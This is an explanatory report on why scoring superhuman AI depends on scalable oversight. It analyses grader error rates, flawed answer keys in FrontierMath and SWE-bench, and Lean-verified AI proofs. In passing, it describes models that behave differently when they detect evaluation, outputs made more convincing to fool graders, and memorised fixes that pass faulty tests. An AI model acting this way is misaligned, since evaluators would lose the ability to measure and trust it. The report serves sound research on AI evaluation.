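# Why evaluating superhuman AI performance depends on scalable oversight

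## What an evaluation consists of and where oversight enters

To evaluate an AI system, people give it tasks, a person or a program scores the results, and the scores support a conclusion about the system. Developers use evaluations to decide what to release, and governments and customers use them to decide what to trust. These decisions depend on sound scoring, which becomes doubtful once a system produces work that its scorers cannot reliably check. Research on scalable oversight addresses this problem by looking for ways that people, or weaker AI models, can supervise systems that may outperform them on the task.

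This problem already arises in practice. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026). Anthropic also says that by August 2026 its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's research and development. Leading means completing most of a task from a high-level request while a human supervises and approves. As Bodkin and colleagues point out, this definition does not require the human to understand the result.

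### One evaluation taken apart

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) compared o1, an OpenAI language model from 2024, with two experienced doctors on 76 patients from the emergency room of a Boston hospital. The *task* was to read what the hospital had on file at a given moment and suggest what might be wrong with the patient. At triage, the earliest of the three moments tested, the file contained a nurse's note, vital signs and a few basic facts. The *output* was a ranked list of up to five diagnoses.

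The next part is the *grader*, the person, program or AI model that turns an output into a score. Here the graders were two further doctors. The preprint *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) describes their procedure. Before marking anything, they each read every patient's entire record, including follow-up visits, and separately wrote down the final diagnosis. They settled any disagreements in person. They then marked every list from 0 (nothing close to the final diagnosis) to 5 (the exact diagnosis appears), without knowing whether a doctor or a model had written it. The researchers had put all the lists into the same format to hide their origin. This seems to have worked, because in the published study one grader answered "can't tell" 84% of the time when guessing the source, and the other 94%.

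The final diagnosis is the *ground truth* in this example, meaning the correct verdict on an output, established independently of the grader being tested. It is only partly independent here, because the same two doctors determined the diagnosis and marked the lists. Nobody else checked whether a given list deserved a 3 or a 4. Even when the diagnosis is known, judging how close a list comes to it is partly a matter of opinion, and the two doctors gave the same mark to only 496 of 911 lists (54%) before discussing them.

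The *score* was the share of lists that earned a 4 or a 5. At triage, o1 scored 67.1% (51 patients), while the two doctors scored 55.3% (42) and 50.0% (38). At admission to a ward or intensive care, when the file contained much more information, o1's lead over the better doctor had shrunk to under three percentage points.

The *conclusion* comes last, and it can be wrong even when the score is right. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* (2026), Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey objected to a press release which said that the model had outperformed doctors in emergency room decisions. The model had written second opinions from text and had made no such decisions. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield added that the study does not analyse which patients the model gets wrong, so a good average could conceal failures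 concentrated in a group such as the elderly. Brodeur and colleagues describe the experiment as a proof of concept, and note that emergency decisions often depend more on where to send a patient and what to do immediately than on diagnostic accuracy.

The word "superhuman" appears in the preprint's title but not in the published version's. It is fair enough if it means "better than the doctors in the comparison", but evaluation depends on whether anyone can still grade the work. Here, a *superhuman task* is one on which the best available human experts cannot reliably judge the system's output unaided. The emergency-room test was an ordinary task by that standard. The model beat doctors who had only the triage file, and doctors who also had the later records graded its answers. Without those records, the graders would have been guessing too.

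### What a system can do and what it tends to do

The Boston study is a *capability evaluation*, which tests what an AI system can do when it tries. A *propensity evaluation* tests what a system tends to do when it has a choice, such as deceiving its user or exceeding its instructions. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) makes much the same distinction.

Most evaluation to date has measured capabilities, and *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) criticises the usual indicators of propensity for only counting instances of a bias or tendency. It proposes a separate mathematical model for propensities. In the standard model of a capability test, the chance of success rises along an S-shaped curve as the system's ability exceeds the difficulty of the task, so more ability never hurts. A propensity can be too strong or too weak, so the new model gives each task a lower and an upper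 bound, and the system does best when its tendency lies between them. For example, a medical adviser could be so cautious that it sends every patient to hospital, or so incautious that it sends none. The researchers tested the model on four tendencies, including risk aversion and ultracrepidarianism, the habit of pronouncing on matters beyond one's knowledge. Among systems of similar capability, differences in propensity led to predictable differences in performance.

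Regulators also use this distinction. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the European Union's code of practice for AI requires model providers to consider propensities, such as a tendency to hallucinate, as well as capabilities when they identify risks.

Both kinds of test require testers to infer something hidden from what they observe. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence, which is having a capability, from performance, which is successfully displaying it. A poor result may mean the system lacks the skill or the testers failed to draw it out. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, therefore count a model as capable of a task if a small or moderate intervention, such as some extra training or a few worked examples in the prompt, can make it perform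 well.

The same problem is worse for propensities. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, the press release for an international assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, says that some models can now tell evaluation from deployment and alter their behaviour accordingly. So although a model that solves a hard problem in a genuine test has shown that it can solve it, a model that behaves honestly in a test may not behave honestly in deployment.

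### Why human graders run out

Sometimes the grader lacks the knowledge to judge an answer. Most people can spot a mistake in a first grader's arithmetic, but few can spot one in doctoral mathematics, as Huyen observes in *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us* (2025). Bowman and colleagues recreated this situation with MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions drawn largely from practice exams. Many of the questions need specialist knowledge that the participants were unlikely to have.

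Ratings may not show when graders lack the knowledge to judge an answer. In *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, a study from Kenya, physicians rated answers from clinicians and five language models. All five models had an estimated probability above 0.9 of a high-quality rating in all 11 domains, with no clear difference between them. The models may have been about equally good, but ratings so close to the top of the scale would look much the same if the models differed in ways the raters could not see.

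Sometimes the grader lacks the time. Bowman and colleagues' other task used questions about short stories of some 5,000 words, which ordinarily take 15 to 30 minutes to read, and allowed participants five minutes. Fluent adult readers could have answered the questions without help if they had been given half an hour. Much real work is also slow to check. Huyen notes, for example, that a grader may have to read a book before checking a summary of it.

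Bodkin and colleagues think the volume of AI output is in danger of overwhelming human oversight long before the output becomes too difficult for experts. They quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who writes that he "barely" looks at raw code any more, though he can presumably still read it.

Sometimes no agreed answer exists. Huyen's example is a good essay, for which nobody can list all the acceptable versions in advance. In medicine, Brodeur and colleagues also tested an early version of o1 on five cases about patient management, where the question was what to do next. Graders used a rubric that 25 physician experts had developed by consensus. The model's median score was 89%, compared with 34% for doctors using conventional resources. These scores measure agreement with the panel, and if a doctor with a different plan thinks the panel was wrong, there is no final diagnosis in a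 later record to settle the dispute.

The remedy depends on which of these limits applies. A grader who lacks time needs a faster way to find the important passages, while one who lacks knowledge needs reasons that a layperson can follow and test. Where no agreed answer exists, either kind of help may make judges more consistent, but it cannot make them right. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, traces the need for scalable oversight to the cost of frequent human evaluation and the complexity of what humans must evaluate, which correspond roughly to time and knowledge. The survey does not list the lack of an agreed answer, and oversight methods probably could not supply one.

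### Two definitions of scalable oversight

The term "scalable oversight" goes back to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which defines it as the problem of ensuring safe behaviour given only limited access to the true objective. Its running example is an office-cleaning robot. The true objective might be how happy the user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours. Nobody can do that for every training run, so the robot learns from quicker signals, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor, and may learn to hide the dirt. One remedy in the paper is to combine a few careful inspections with many quick signals, and to have the system learn when the quick signals are reliable.

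Bowman and colleagues define scalable oversight as the supervision of systems that "potentially outperform us" in most of the skills a task requires, and most later work uses this definition. Supervision can be labels, reward signals or critiques. It has to stay reliable after models reach broadly human level, including when a model is trying to mislead its supervisors.

Under the older definition, from 2016, the supervisor can obtain correct judgements, but only a few, because each takes so much effort. Under the newer one, from 2022, the supervisor may be unable to obtain a correct judgement however much effort is spent. A laboratory that cannot read all its AI-written code has the 2016 problem. If its best engineers read a piece of code closely and still cannot tell whether it is safe, it has the 2022 problem. Methods for addressing either problem remain mostly experimental. Bodkin and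 colleagues report progress in limited scenarios but no documented case of a leading AI company using such protocols in production.

### Judging to train and judging to measure

Suppose developers used the marks from the Boston study as rewards in further training, making the model more likely to produce high-scoring lists. The same marks would then serve as a training signal that changes the system, rather than as a measurement of it.

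Training and measurement put different demands on a grader. Training typically needs judgements on many outputs, while a measurement can rest on a sample; 76 patients were enough for the Boston team to report a difference at triage. An evaluator can therefore spend hours on a single output. Amodei and colleagues build this difference into a proposal in which a learning system sees its reward on only a small fraction of its attempts, but the experimenters evaluate it on the reward from all of them. They suggest starting with 10%. The shortage of rewards in this set-up affects only training.

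Grader errors also have different effects in training and evaluation. Training pushes a system towards whatever the grader rewards, including what it rewards by mistake. An error in evaluation does not change the system, but it misleads the people who rely on the score. Random errors make a comparison between two systems less precise, while a blind spot that favours one of them can reverse the result, and a larger sample does not correct it.

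So a shortage of time is much less of an obstacle to measurement than to training, at least while each output is short enough to check. A shortage of knowledge hinders both equally. Most research on scalable oversight is about training, but this report is about how measurement depends on it.

### The claim to be tested

A superhuman task is, by definition, one that unaided humans cannot judge reliably. If the score has to come from a judge, it depends on a method that lets a weaker judge assess a stronger system, and it can be no better than that method. The claim is therefore that evaluating superhuman AI performance depends on scalable oversight, and that nobody can say how capable or well-behaved a superhuman system is until such methods work and there are grounds for believing that they do. The claim would be wrong, or at least much too broad, if people could score most of the tasks that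 matter without a judge, as they score a chess game by its result, or could estimate a system's accuracy without knowing the answers.

The claim that evaluating superhuman AI depends on scalable oversight is informative only if "scalable oversight" means particular methods that could fail, such as AI-written critiques or debates between models. If the term covers anything that might work, the claim is true by definition but uninformative. *Safetywashing* (2024), a critique of AI safety benchmarks, lists this definitional version among "dubious intuitive arguments", describing it as the idea that scalable oversight must be necessary because there is no other way to supervise a superhuman system.

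The same list includes the opposite intuition, that other tools, such as anomaly detectors and AI lie detectors, could replace scalable oversight. They might, but someone would have to show that a lie detector works on lies that no human can otherwise recognise, and that looks a lot like the original problem.

Huyen describes oversight as depending on evaluation. In her account, scalable oversight is concerned with training models more capable than humans, which requires a reliable way to evaluate the models and benchmark their progress. Both dependences can be true, which makes the problem circular. Evaluators need oversight methods to score a superhuman system, and the developers of those methods need evaluations to find out whether they work. The obvious place to start is with tasks where somebody can still establish the ground truth independently. Sandwiching experiments use such tasks,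 with non-experts overseeing a model that knows more than they do and experts checking the result at the end.

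## How a score loses its meaning when the grader knows less than the system

A grader who cannot reliably judge a system's work can still give it a score. How informative that score is depends on how often the grader rejects correct outputs and accepts wrong ones. These mistakes can hide most of the difference between a mediocre system and an excellent one.

### What two error rates do to a score

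Suppose every output is either correct or wrong, and the grader either accepts or rejects it. Let *p* be the true share of correct outputs, which is what the evaluator wants to know. Let *t* be the chance that the grader accepts a correct output, and *f* the chance that the grader accepts a wrong one. The observed score, *q*, is the share of outputs that the grader accepts:

*q* = *p* × *t* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

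An evaluator who knows *t* and *f* can turn this around to recover the true share:

*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*t* − *f*)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) credits the correction to Rogan and Gladen, who proposed it in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect screening test.

Take two systems, one correct 60% of the time and the other 90%, and give both to a good grader and a weak one.

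| System | Score from the good grader (*t* = 0.95, *f* = 0.05) | Score from the weak grader (*t* = 0.70, *f* = 0.60) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct 60% of the time | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Correct 90% of the time | 0.86 | 0.69 |

The true gap between the systems is 30 points, but the good grader reports a gap of 27 points and the weak grader reports a gap of three. In general, the reported gap is the true gap multiplied by *t* − *f*, where *t* is the rate at which the grader accepts right outputs and *f* is the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. If the two rates are equal, the reported gap is zero.

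The weak grader would give a system that got everything wrong a score of 0.60 and a perfect system 0.70, so the scores of any two systems would differ by at most 0.10. A bigger test helps to detect differences within that range, but it has to be much bigger. The good grader needs to mark only about 20 outputs from each system for the expected gap to reach twice its standard error, while the weak grader would have to mark nearly 2,000 from each.

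Some real graders are this weak. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had AI models judge answers to questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark covering many academic subjects. When Mistral Large judged the biology answers of Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, the estimate of *t* − *f* was 0.09, with a margin of error that included zero.

### Correcting the score takes the missing answers

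The weak grader's scores are still usable in principle, but correcting them is sensitive to small errors in *t*. An evaluator who knows that *t* is 0.70 and *f* is 0.60 can correct the score of 0.69 back to 0.90. If the evaluator believes that *t* is 0.75, the same calculation gives 0.60. The same five-point mistake about the good grader's *t* would only move the estimate from 0.90 to 0.85.

To estimate *t* and *f*, an evaluator has to see how the grader marks outputs whose correct verdict is already known. Suppose half of these outputs are correct and half are wrong. By the variance formula that Lee and colleagues use, estimating the 90% system's accuracy to within five points, with 95% confidence, would take about 150 of them for the good grader and about 53,000 for the weak one. Someone who can establish correct verdicts could measure the system's accuracy to the same precision without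 the grader, from about 140 randomly chosen outputs. So calibration saves little labour unless the same estimates of *t* and *f* can be used for many systems.

Fiedler tested that shortcut and found that it can fail badly. In the biology case, the same judge had a *t* − *f* of 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen 2.5 7B's. Using one model's error rates for both can produce a confident estimate that the less accurate model is better, as happened in the MMLU-Pro study. In Fiedler's simulations, the corrected comparison was worse than the raw one when the error rates differed enough between models.

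Another shortcut is to test the grader on easier tasks, where people know the answers, but it may do worse on hard ones. In *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) had two AI graders mark five models' answers to 4,181 olympiad-style mathematics problems. One grader was Omni-Judge, a low-cost model that the benchmark's creators had trained for the job, and the other was OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. Omni-Judge gave Gemini 3 Pro a score 3.3 points lower than GPT-5 mini did on the easiest quarter of the problems and 12.0 points lower on the hardest quarter, so error rates from the easy problems would probably have been a poor guide to the hard ones.

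Lee and colleagues say their method assumes that humans can assess whether a response is correct. On a superhuman task, by definition, humans cannot do this reliably without help. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on scalable oversight, calls this a potential "dependency trap". People want AI to extend their abilities where expert judgement is unreliable, but they need human judgement to be confident that the AI is reliable there.

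### Chess moves graded by grandmasters

So far *t* and *f* have been fixed properties of a grader, but David Manheim considers how they change as the system improves. In *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, he imagines evaluators in 1970 who track the progress of chess programs by asking grandmasters to grade the programs' moves. The programs are still much weaker than grandmasters, and the method works for decades because a move that a grandmaster considers a blunder almost always is one. By the late 1990s it stops working because the moves grandmasters would play are not always the ones that win. A decade later every engine is better than the best humans, so the grades are meaningless.

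In the formula, *t* falls as the engine finds good moves that grandmasters think are bad. Suppose the good grader faces a 90% system whose correct outputs are often unfamiliar, so that *t* drops from 0.95 to 0.60. The better system then scores about 0.55, lower than the 0.59 that the same grader gave the 60% system.

Errors in *f* can mislead in the other direction. If the 60% system learns to make its wrong outputs more convincing, and *f* rises from 0.05 to 0.45, its score rises from 0.59 to 0.75 with no increase in correct outputs.

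Manheim gives the example of a system that detects cancer on a scan where no human can see it. Measured against doctors' labels, it scores worse than a system that misses the same tumours, because such labels reward imitating the doctors. If doctors label 90% of scans correctly, a perfect system scores 90%, while a system that copies the doctors, mistakes included, scores 100%.

Manheim concludes that when AI becomes superhuman in most domains, "we won't know it". His examples don't all support so strong a claim. Chess engines can play each other, as he says, and some of the patients with invisible tumours will later develop visible ones, if anyone checks. His best example is a system that recommends a drug doctors consider harmful. They will refuse to prescribe it, so nobody will observe whether it would have worked.

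### Answer keys are graders too

Many benchmarks use a fixed answer key instead of live graders. This removes some of the inconsistency, but the key is still limited to what its writers knew. If 10% of its answers are wrong, a perfect system scores 90%.

Ballon and colleagues found an incomplete answer key for a problem that asks for all pairs of positive whole numbers *m* and *n* for which *mn* − 1 divides *m*² + *n*². The key lists four pairs, none containing a number larger than 3. GPT-5 correctly answered with a general equation that covers more pairs, including 9 and 2, for which *mn* − 1 is 17 and *m*² + *n*² is 85, or five times 17. GPT-5 mini followed its instructions to trust the key and marked the answer wrong, while Omni-Judge marked it right, but for the wrong reasons.

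Answer keys also contain errors outside mathematics. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) audits a tax benchmark whose reference answers come from a program. The program omitted an instruction that a certain amount cannot fall below zero, and restoring it changed 27 of the 300 reference answers.

Errors in an answer key can distort rankings as well as scores. *Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark* (2026) uses reference answers written by a language model, and argues that errors in them affect all models equally and so do not distort rankings. This is right if the errors are scattered at random. A key that is wrong on 10% of problems would turn scores of 60% and 90% into roughly 54% and 81%, in the same order. But a model that has learned from the same faulty sources as the key will gain marks for repeating the key's mistakes. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response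 Theory* (2026) advises developers to look for overlap with benchmark data when a model agrees unusually often with reference answers that stronger, independent models reject.

Even if errors in the answer key don't change how models rank, they account for a growing share of the models' measured errors as the models improve and make fewer genuine mistakes. On ImageNet-Hard, an image-recognition benchmark, *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports that between 42% and 48% of the errors of each of the five most accurate models fell on images flagged as mislabelled. Nearly half of these models' apparent room for improvement may therefore not exist.

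### The errors in FrontierMath

FrontierMath shows how many errors experts can miss. It is a set of several hundred unpublished mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems, which typically take a specialist several hours and sometimes days. A program marks the answers, so no AI judge is involved. Tiers 1 to 3 form the main set, and Tier 4 contains the hardest problems.

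When Epoch first released FrontierMath, it estimated that 7% of the problems had errors. In October 2025, in *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, it reported knowing of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems, but assumed an error rate of 10% to be safe. On 11 May 2026, Epoch announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that it believed most of the flags were valid. A human review followed.

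The corrected version came out on 12 June. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), the update addressed errors in 42% of problems. Epoch corrected 123 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 12 in Tier 4. It removed five more from Tiers 1 to 3 and seven more from Tier 4, leaving 338 of the original 350.

AI systems helped to find the errors, though Epoch's notice does not say which ones. A model that also appears on the leaderboard could, in principle, flag the problems on which it disagrees with the answer key and benefit from the corrections. Human review guards against this, but it depends on mathematicians being able to tell which answer is right once someone has pointed out a possible mistake. That is much easier than finding the mistake among hundreds of hard problems.

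Some errors had already come to light. The changelog of *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that in January 2026 Epoch found a fault in its automatic grader that affected one Tier 4 problem. Regrading showed that GPT-5 Pro and four versions of GPT-5.2 had solved the problem. In a private set of 48, one problem is worth about two percentage points.

The corrections changed the models' scores much more than their rankings. *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Epoch's newsletter, describes the errors as "small but critical" and reports that rankings were similar on the corrected version but scores were higher for all models. Claude Fable 5 led at the time with 87% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 88% on Tier 4. Epoch's earlier announcement, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, reports that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% and 38% on the uncorrected version. Because these scores come from different models, the difference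 should not be attributed entirely to the corrections.

Errors in the answer key may also have distorted Epoch's forecast of October 2025. Epoch had run GPT-5 32 times on Tiers 1 to 3 and found that it solved fewer new problems with each doubling of the number of runs. Epoch expected GPT-5 to level off below 50%, and all the models it had tested to level off below 70% combined. After subtracting 10% for faulty problems, it judged that about 20% of the benchmark was out of reach for the models of the day. Epoch was right to subtract faulty problems, but the review later addressed errors in 128 of the 300 problems in these tiers, or 43%. A model that solves a problem correctly will rarely match a wrong answer in the key, however many times it tries. Some of the problems that seemed too hard for the models therefore probably had wrong answers in the key.

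### Three explanations for a flat score

Three successive models could all score 70% on a test for different reasons. They may have stopped improving and really get 70% right. They may have improved, but the grader accepts only 70% of correct outputs, so even a perfect system could not do better. Or the test may be saturated, meaning the models already solve every sound question and the remaining 30% are broken. Saturation more often appears as a score near 100%, and Huyen defines it as a perfect score, but faulty questions can lower the highest achievable score.

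These explanations call for different responses, and the score alone cannot distinguish between them. Someone has to recheck the outputs that the grader rejected.

| Explanation | What the recheck finds | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The system has stopped improving | The rejected outputs really are wrong | Keep the test, since the score is right |
| The grader is at its limit | Many rejected outputs are correct | Find a better grader |
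| The test is saturated | Few rejections, or rejections mainly on broken questions | Write new, harder questions |

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports a recheck of this kind, in which experts sorted apparent mistakes into model errors, grader errors and benchmark errors. The grader errors came mainly from rule-based programs that failed to recognise correct answers written in an equivalent mathematical form. After regrading, the leading physics benchmarks were close to saturation.

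Ballon and colleagues did something similar for their mathematics test. Two mathematicians examined 100 of the 338 cases in which the two AI graders had disagreed about an answer from GPT-5. In 14 of them, the problem or its reference answer was faulty. Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the remaining cases, usually because it failed to recognize that two expressions were equal. In one case, the expressions differed only in how far a fraction was simplified. Omni-Judge was given the reference answer every time, so a grader can fall behind the system even when it doesn't have to solve the problem itself.

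The choice of grader also changed the ranking, and Gemini 3 Pro moved to first place when GPT-5 mini did the grading. But GPT-5 mini was not always reliable. On 28 problems in the original benchmark, GPT-5 correctly replied that it could not answer because a figure or other information was missing. GPT-5 mini marked all 28 replies wrong and Omni-Judge marked 27 wrong, so GPT-5 lost marks that it could not have recovered by getting better at mathematics.

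These rechecks worked because experts could still settle the disputed cases. If nobody can settle them, flat and rising scores both remain ambiguous.

### What would make the dependence claim false

Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama make the claim most directly in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025). They argue that on tasks requiring deep knowledge of several fields, even the best experts know only one narrow area and cannot tell whether an advanced system is correct, so they propose a scalable oversight method for both evaluation and training. Manheim's essay supports the premise that human grading breaks down, but he does not propose scalable oversight as the remedy.

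Under the formula, an uncorrected score is off by *f* for a system that gets everything wrong and by 1 − *t* for a system that gets everything right, with smaller errors in between. So a score is within five points of the truth for every possible system only if *t* is at least 0.95 and *f* is at most 0.05. If some grader meets this standard on superhuman tasks without help from critiques, debate or other oversight methods, the claim fails for those tasks. By definition, an unaided human cannot meet it, but a program that runs code or checks a proof might, if its tests are sound.

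Less accurate graders would be good enough if *t* and *f* were known, far enough apart, and stable across the systems being compared. The claim that evaluation depends on scalable oversight would then fail if evaluators could estimate both rates without knowing the right answers.

An evaluator needs less information to rank systems than to score them. If *t* is greater than *f*, and both are the same for every system, a better system has a higher expected score, even if the evaluator knows neither number. The grandmasters of 1970 could have ranked chess programs on this basis. The claim that evaluation depends on scalable oversight is therefore weaker for rankings than for absolute scores. Its defenders can reply that we shouldn't expect equal error rates when one of the systems has overtaken the grader, and Fiedler's biology case shows how unequal they can be even for two small models.

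A grader must be more accurate when successes are rare. Suppose a system solves 1% of the open mathematical problems it attempts. The good grader would accept about 6% of its attempts, and only one in six of the accepted solutions would be correct. For nine in ten to be correct, *f* would have to fall from 0.05 to about 0.001. Expert refereeing may come close to that, but it is slow. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* describes mathematicians who met at Harvard for two days to referee AI-written proofs, a process that usually takes half a year or more for a single proof. They passed proofs whose flaws looked minor and easy to repair, but some proofs were such close calls that the final scores remained slightly uncertain.

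## Tasks that can be scored without a judge

A chess program that beats every human opponent is superhuman at chess, and nobody has to understand its moves to know this. Evaluators can also check a proof with a program, run code against tests, or wait to see whether a prediction comes true. Tasks like these make the strongest case against the claim that evaluation depends on scalable oversight. People still have to judge some things, such as whether a theorem is stated correctly or a test is fair, but that may be far easier than judging the work itself.

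### Proofs that a program checks

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics. A person or an AI writes a formal statement and then a proof in steps small enough for a short program, the kernel, to check. The kernel tests whether each step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results, and it rejects the whole proof if any step fails. This works just as well for a thousand-page proof that nobody can follow.

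On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, an unreleased model developed the solution in about 88 hours, and formalising and verifying it took another 17. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians believe the 166-page proof is technically correct but have learned very little from it. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) explains that they think it is worth the effort because of the Lean version. The proof is a very good example of superhuman performance that people can measure without understanding it.

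The kernel does not check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. In Lean's natural numbers, for instance, 3 − 5 equals 0 because there are no negative natural numbers. Someone who uses them to formalise a claim about ordinary subtraction can end up with a valid proof of a different claim.

The Navier–Stokes case also involved a translation error, but in the proof rather than the statement. Hansen (2026) showed in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that the Lean proof does not match the proof in the paper. Hansen's team noticed only after two weeks of detailed checking, according to Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein*, and OpenAI has confirmed the mismatch. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution. OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

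This is a serious problem for a mathematician who wants to learn from the paper, since the Lean code no longer verifies the written argument. It hardly matters to an evaluator who only wants to know whether the model can solve the problem. The evaluator needs the formal statement to match the problem, and a statement is usually much shorter than its proof.

Hansen also argues that faithful translation is in general harder than the halting problem, which no program can solve in every case. The argument covers all mathematical text, however ambiguous, and a mathematician can still compare a particular statement with a particular problem. A benchmark can also avoid most of the difficulty by posing its problems in Lean from the start. Experts then check each statement once, and every system attempts the same statements.

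Some statements are hard to check, though. In late October OpenAI announced that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework underlying particle physics, exists in the mathematical sense. A committee of five physicists initially kept the 1,147-page proof private, then released it. According to *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, a hostile blog post, the committee's assessment of the main result was mostly a check that the Lean code agrees with the claims in prose. The post also rejects OpenAI's description of another part of the material as a completion of the Standard Model of particle physics, because the construction has no Higgs field. A proof checker could not settle that dispute, because it is about what a theory must contain to count as a completion of the Standard Model.

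### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The manuscripts came from an evaluation in which the model was given roughly 4,000 problems. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had expanded these evaluations after its existing mathematics benchmarks saturated. Open problems have no answer key, so scoring them requires checking the proofs. About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

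If each family counts as one problem, OpenAI claims full or partial solutions to about 9% of the problems it posed, and has Lean proofs for about 4%. In the formula for an imperfect grader, *f* is close to zero for a proof checker, so the observed score is *p* × *t*, where *t* is the chance that a correct result also comes with a Lean proof. The observed score can't exceed the true one, so 4% is a lower bound on the model's rate of progress on these problems, provided that the formal statements are right. The share of problems with Lean proofs would be a poor basis for comparing two models, because the model that is better at writing Lean would have the higher *t*.

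Nobody outside OpenAI can say how impressive 4% or 9% is without knowing how hard the 4,000 problems were. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants OpenAI to also publish the problems its model failed to solve.

By the end of November, press reports had described no independent verdict on the whole collection. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after publication because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint adds that OpenAI revised 14 others. Accounts differ on who caught the errors. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* relays OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found them, while Infobae credits outside experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals. The panel of mathematicians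 that OpenAI consulted about the release has not endorsed the findings, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries about the majority that have no Lean proof, which mathematicians must still referee. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI wrote of an earlier set of research-level problems that "correctness is hard to establish without expert review".

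Three withdrawals out of 722 do not establish an error rate, because the press reports do not mention anyone refereeing a random sample. If 90% of the unformalised manuscripts are sound, refereeing a random sample of 60 would be enough to estimate that share to within about eight percentage points. But the referees would have to be able to follow the arguments. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts "AI garbage" and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him.

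A proof checker doesn't test whether a result is new, either. In August 2026 OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, with proofs formalised in Lean. According to the initial press release, the problems had gone at least a decade without progress on the main result. But experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from the recent literature without properly citing them. The proofs may be correct, but anyone who wants to conclude that a system does original research needs a person or another system that knows the literature.

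### Code that has to pass tests

SWE-bench is a set of programming tasks built from real problem reports in open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of the problem and the project's code, and has to write a fix. A program then runs tests that the model has not seen. Some fail on the original code and should pass after the fix, while others already pass and should keep passing. The model solves the task only if every test passes. Nobody reads the code, so in principle this method could score code that no human could follow.

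The tests check the program's behavior only in the cases someone thought to include. Evaluators still have to trust that the tests cover every requirement in the description and add no others, and that the model did not learn the answers in training.

OpenAI had already tried to verify the tests in 2024, when it had software engineers review 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, three to a task, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Its later audit, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026), covered 138 of these tasks that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and 59.4% had serious faults. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. One test imported a function named `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so solutions that used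 another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behavior that the description left out. One task described a single bug, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three.

About 82 of the 500 tasks are faulty. A model that worked only from the descriptions could therefore score about 84% at most, unless it guessed well, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. Progress had slowed to six percentage points in six months, and the faulty tests account for much of the slowdown. Memorization made the problem worse, because a model that has memorized the original fix is more likely to meet requirements that the description omits. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the description for some tasks.

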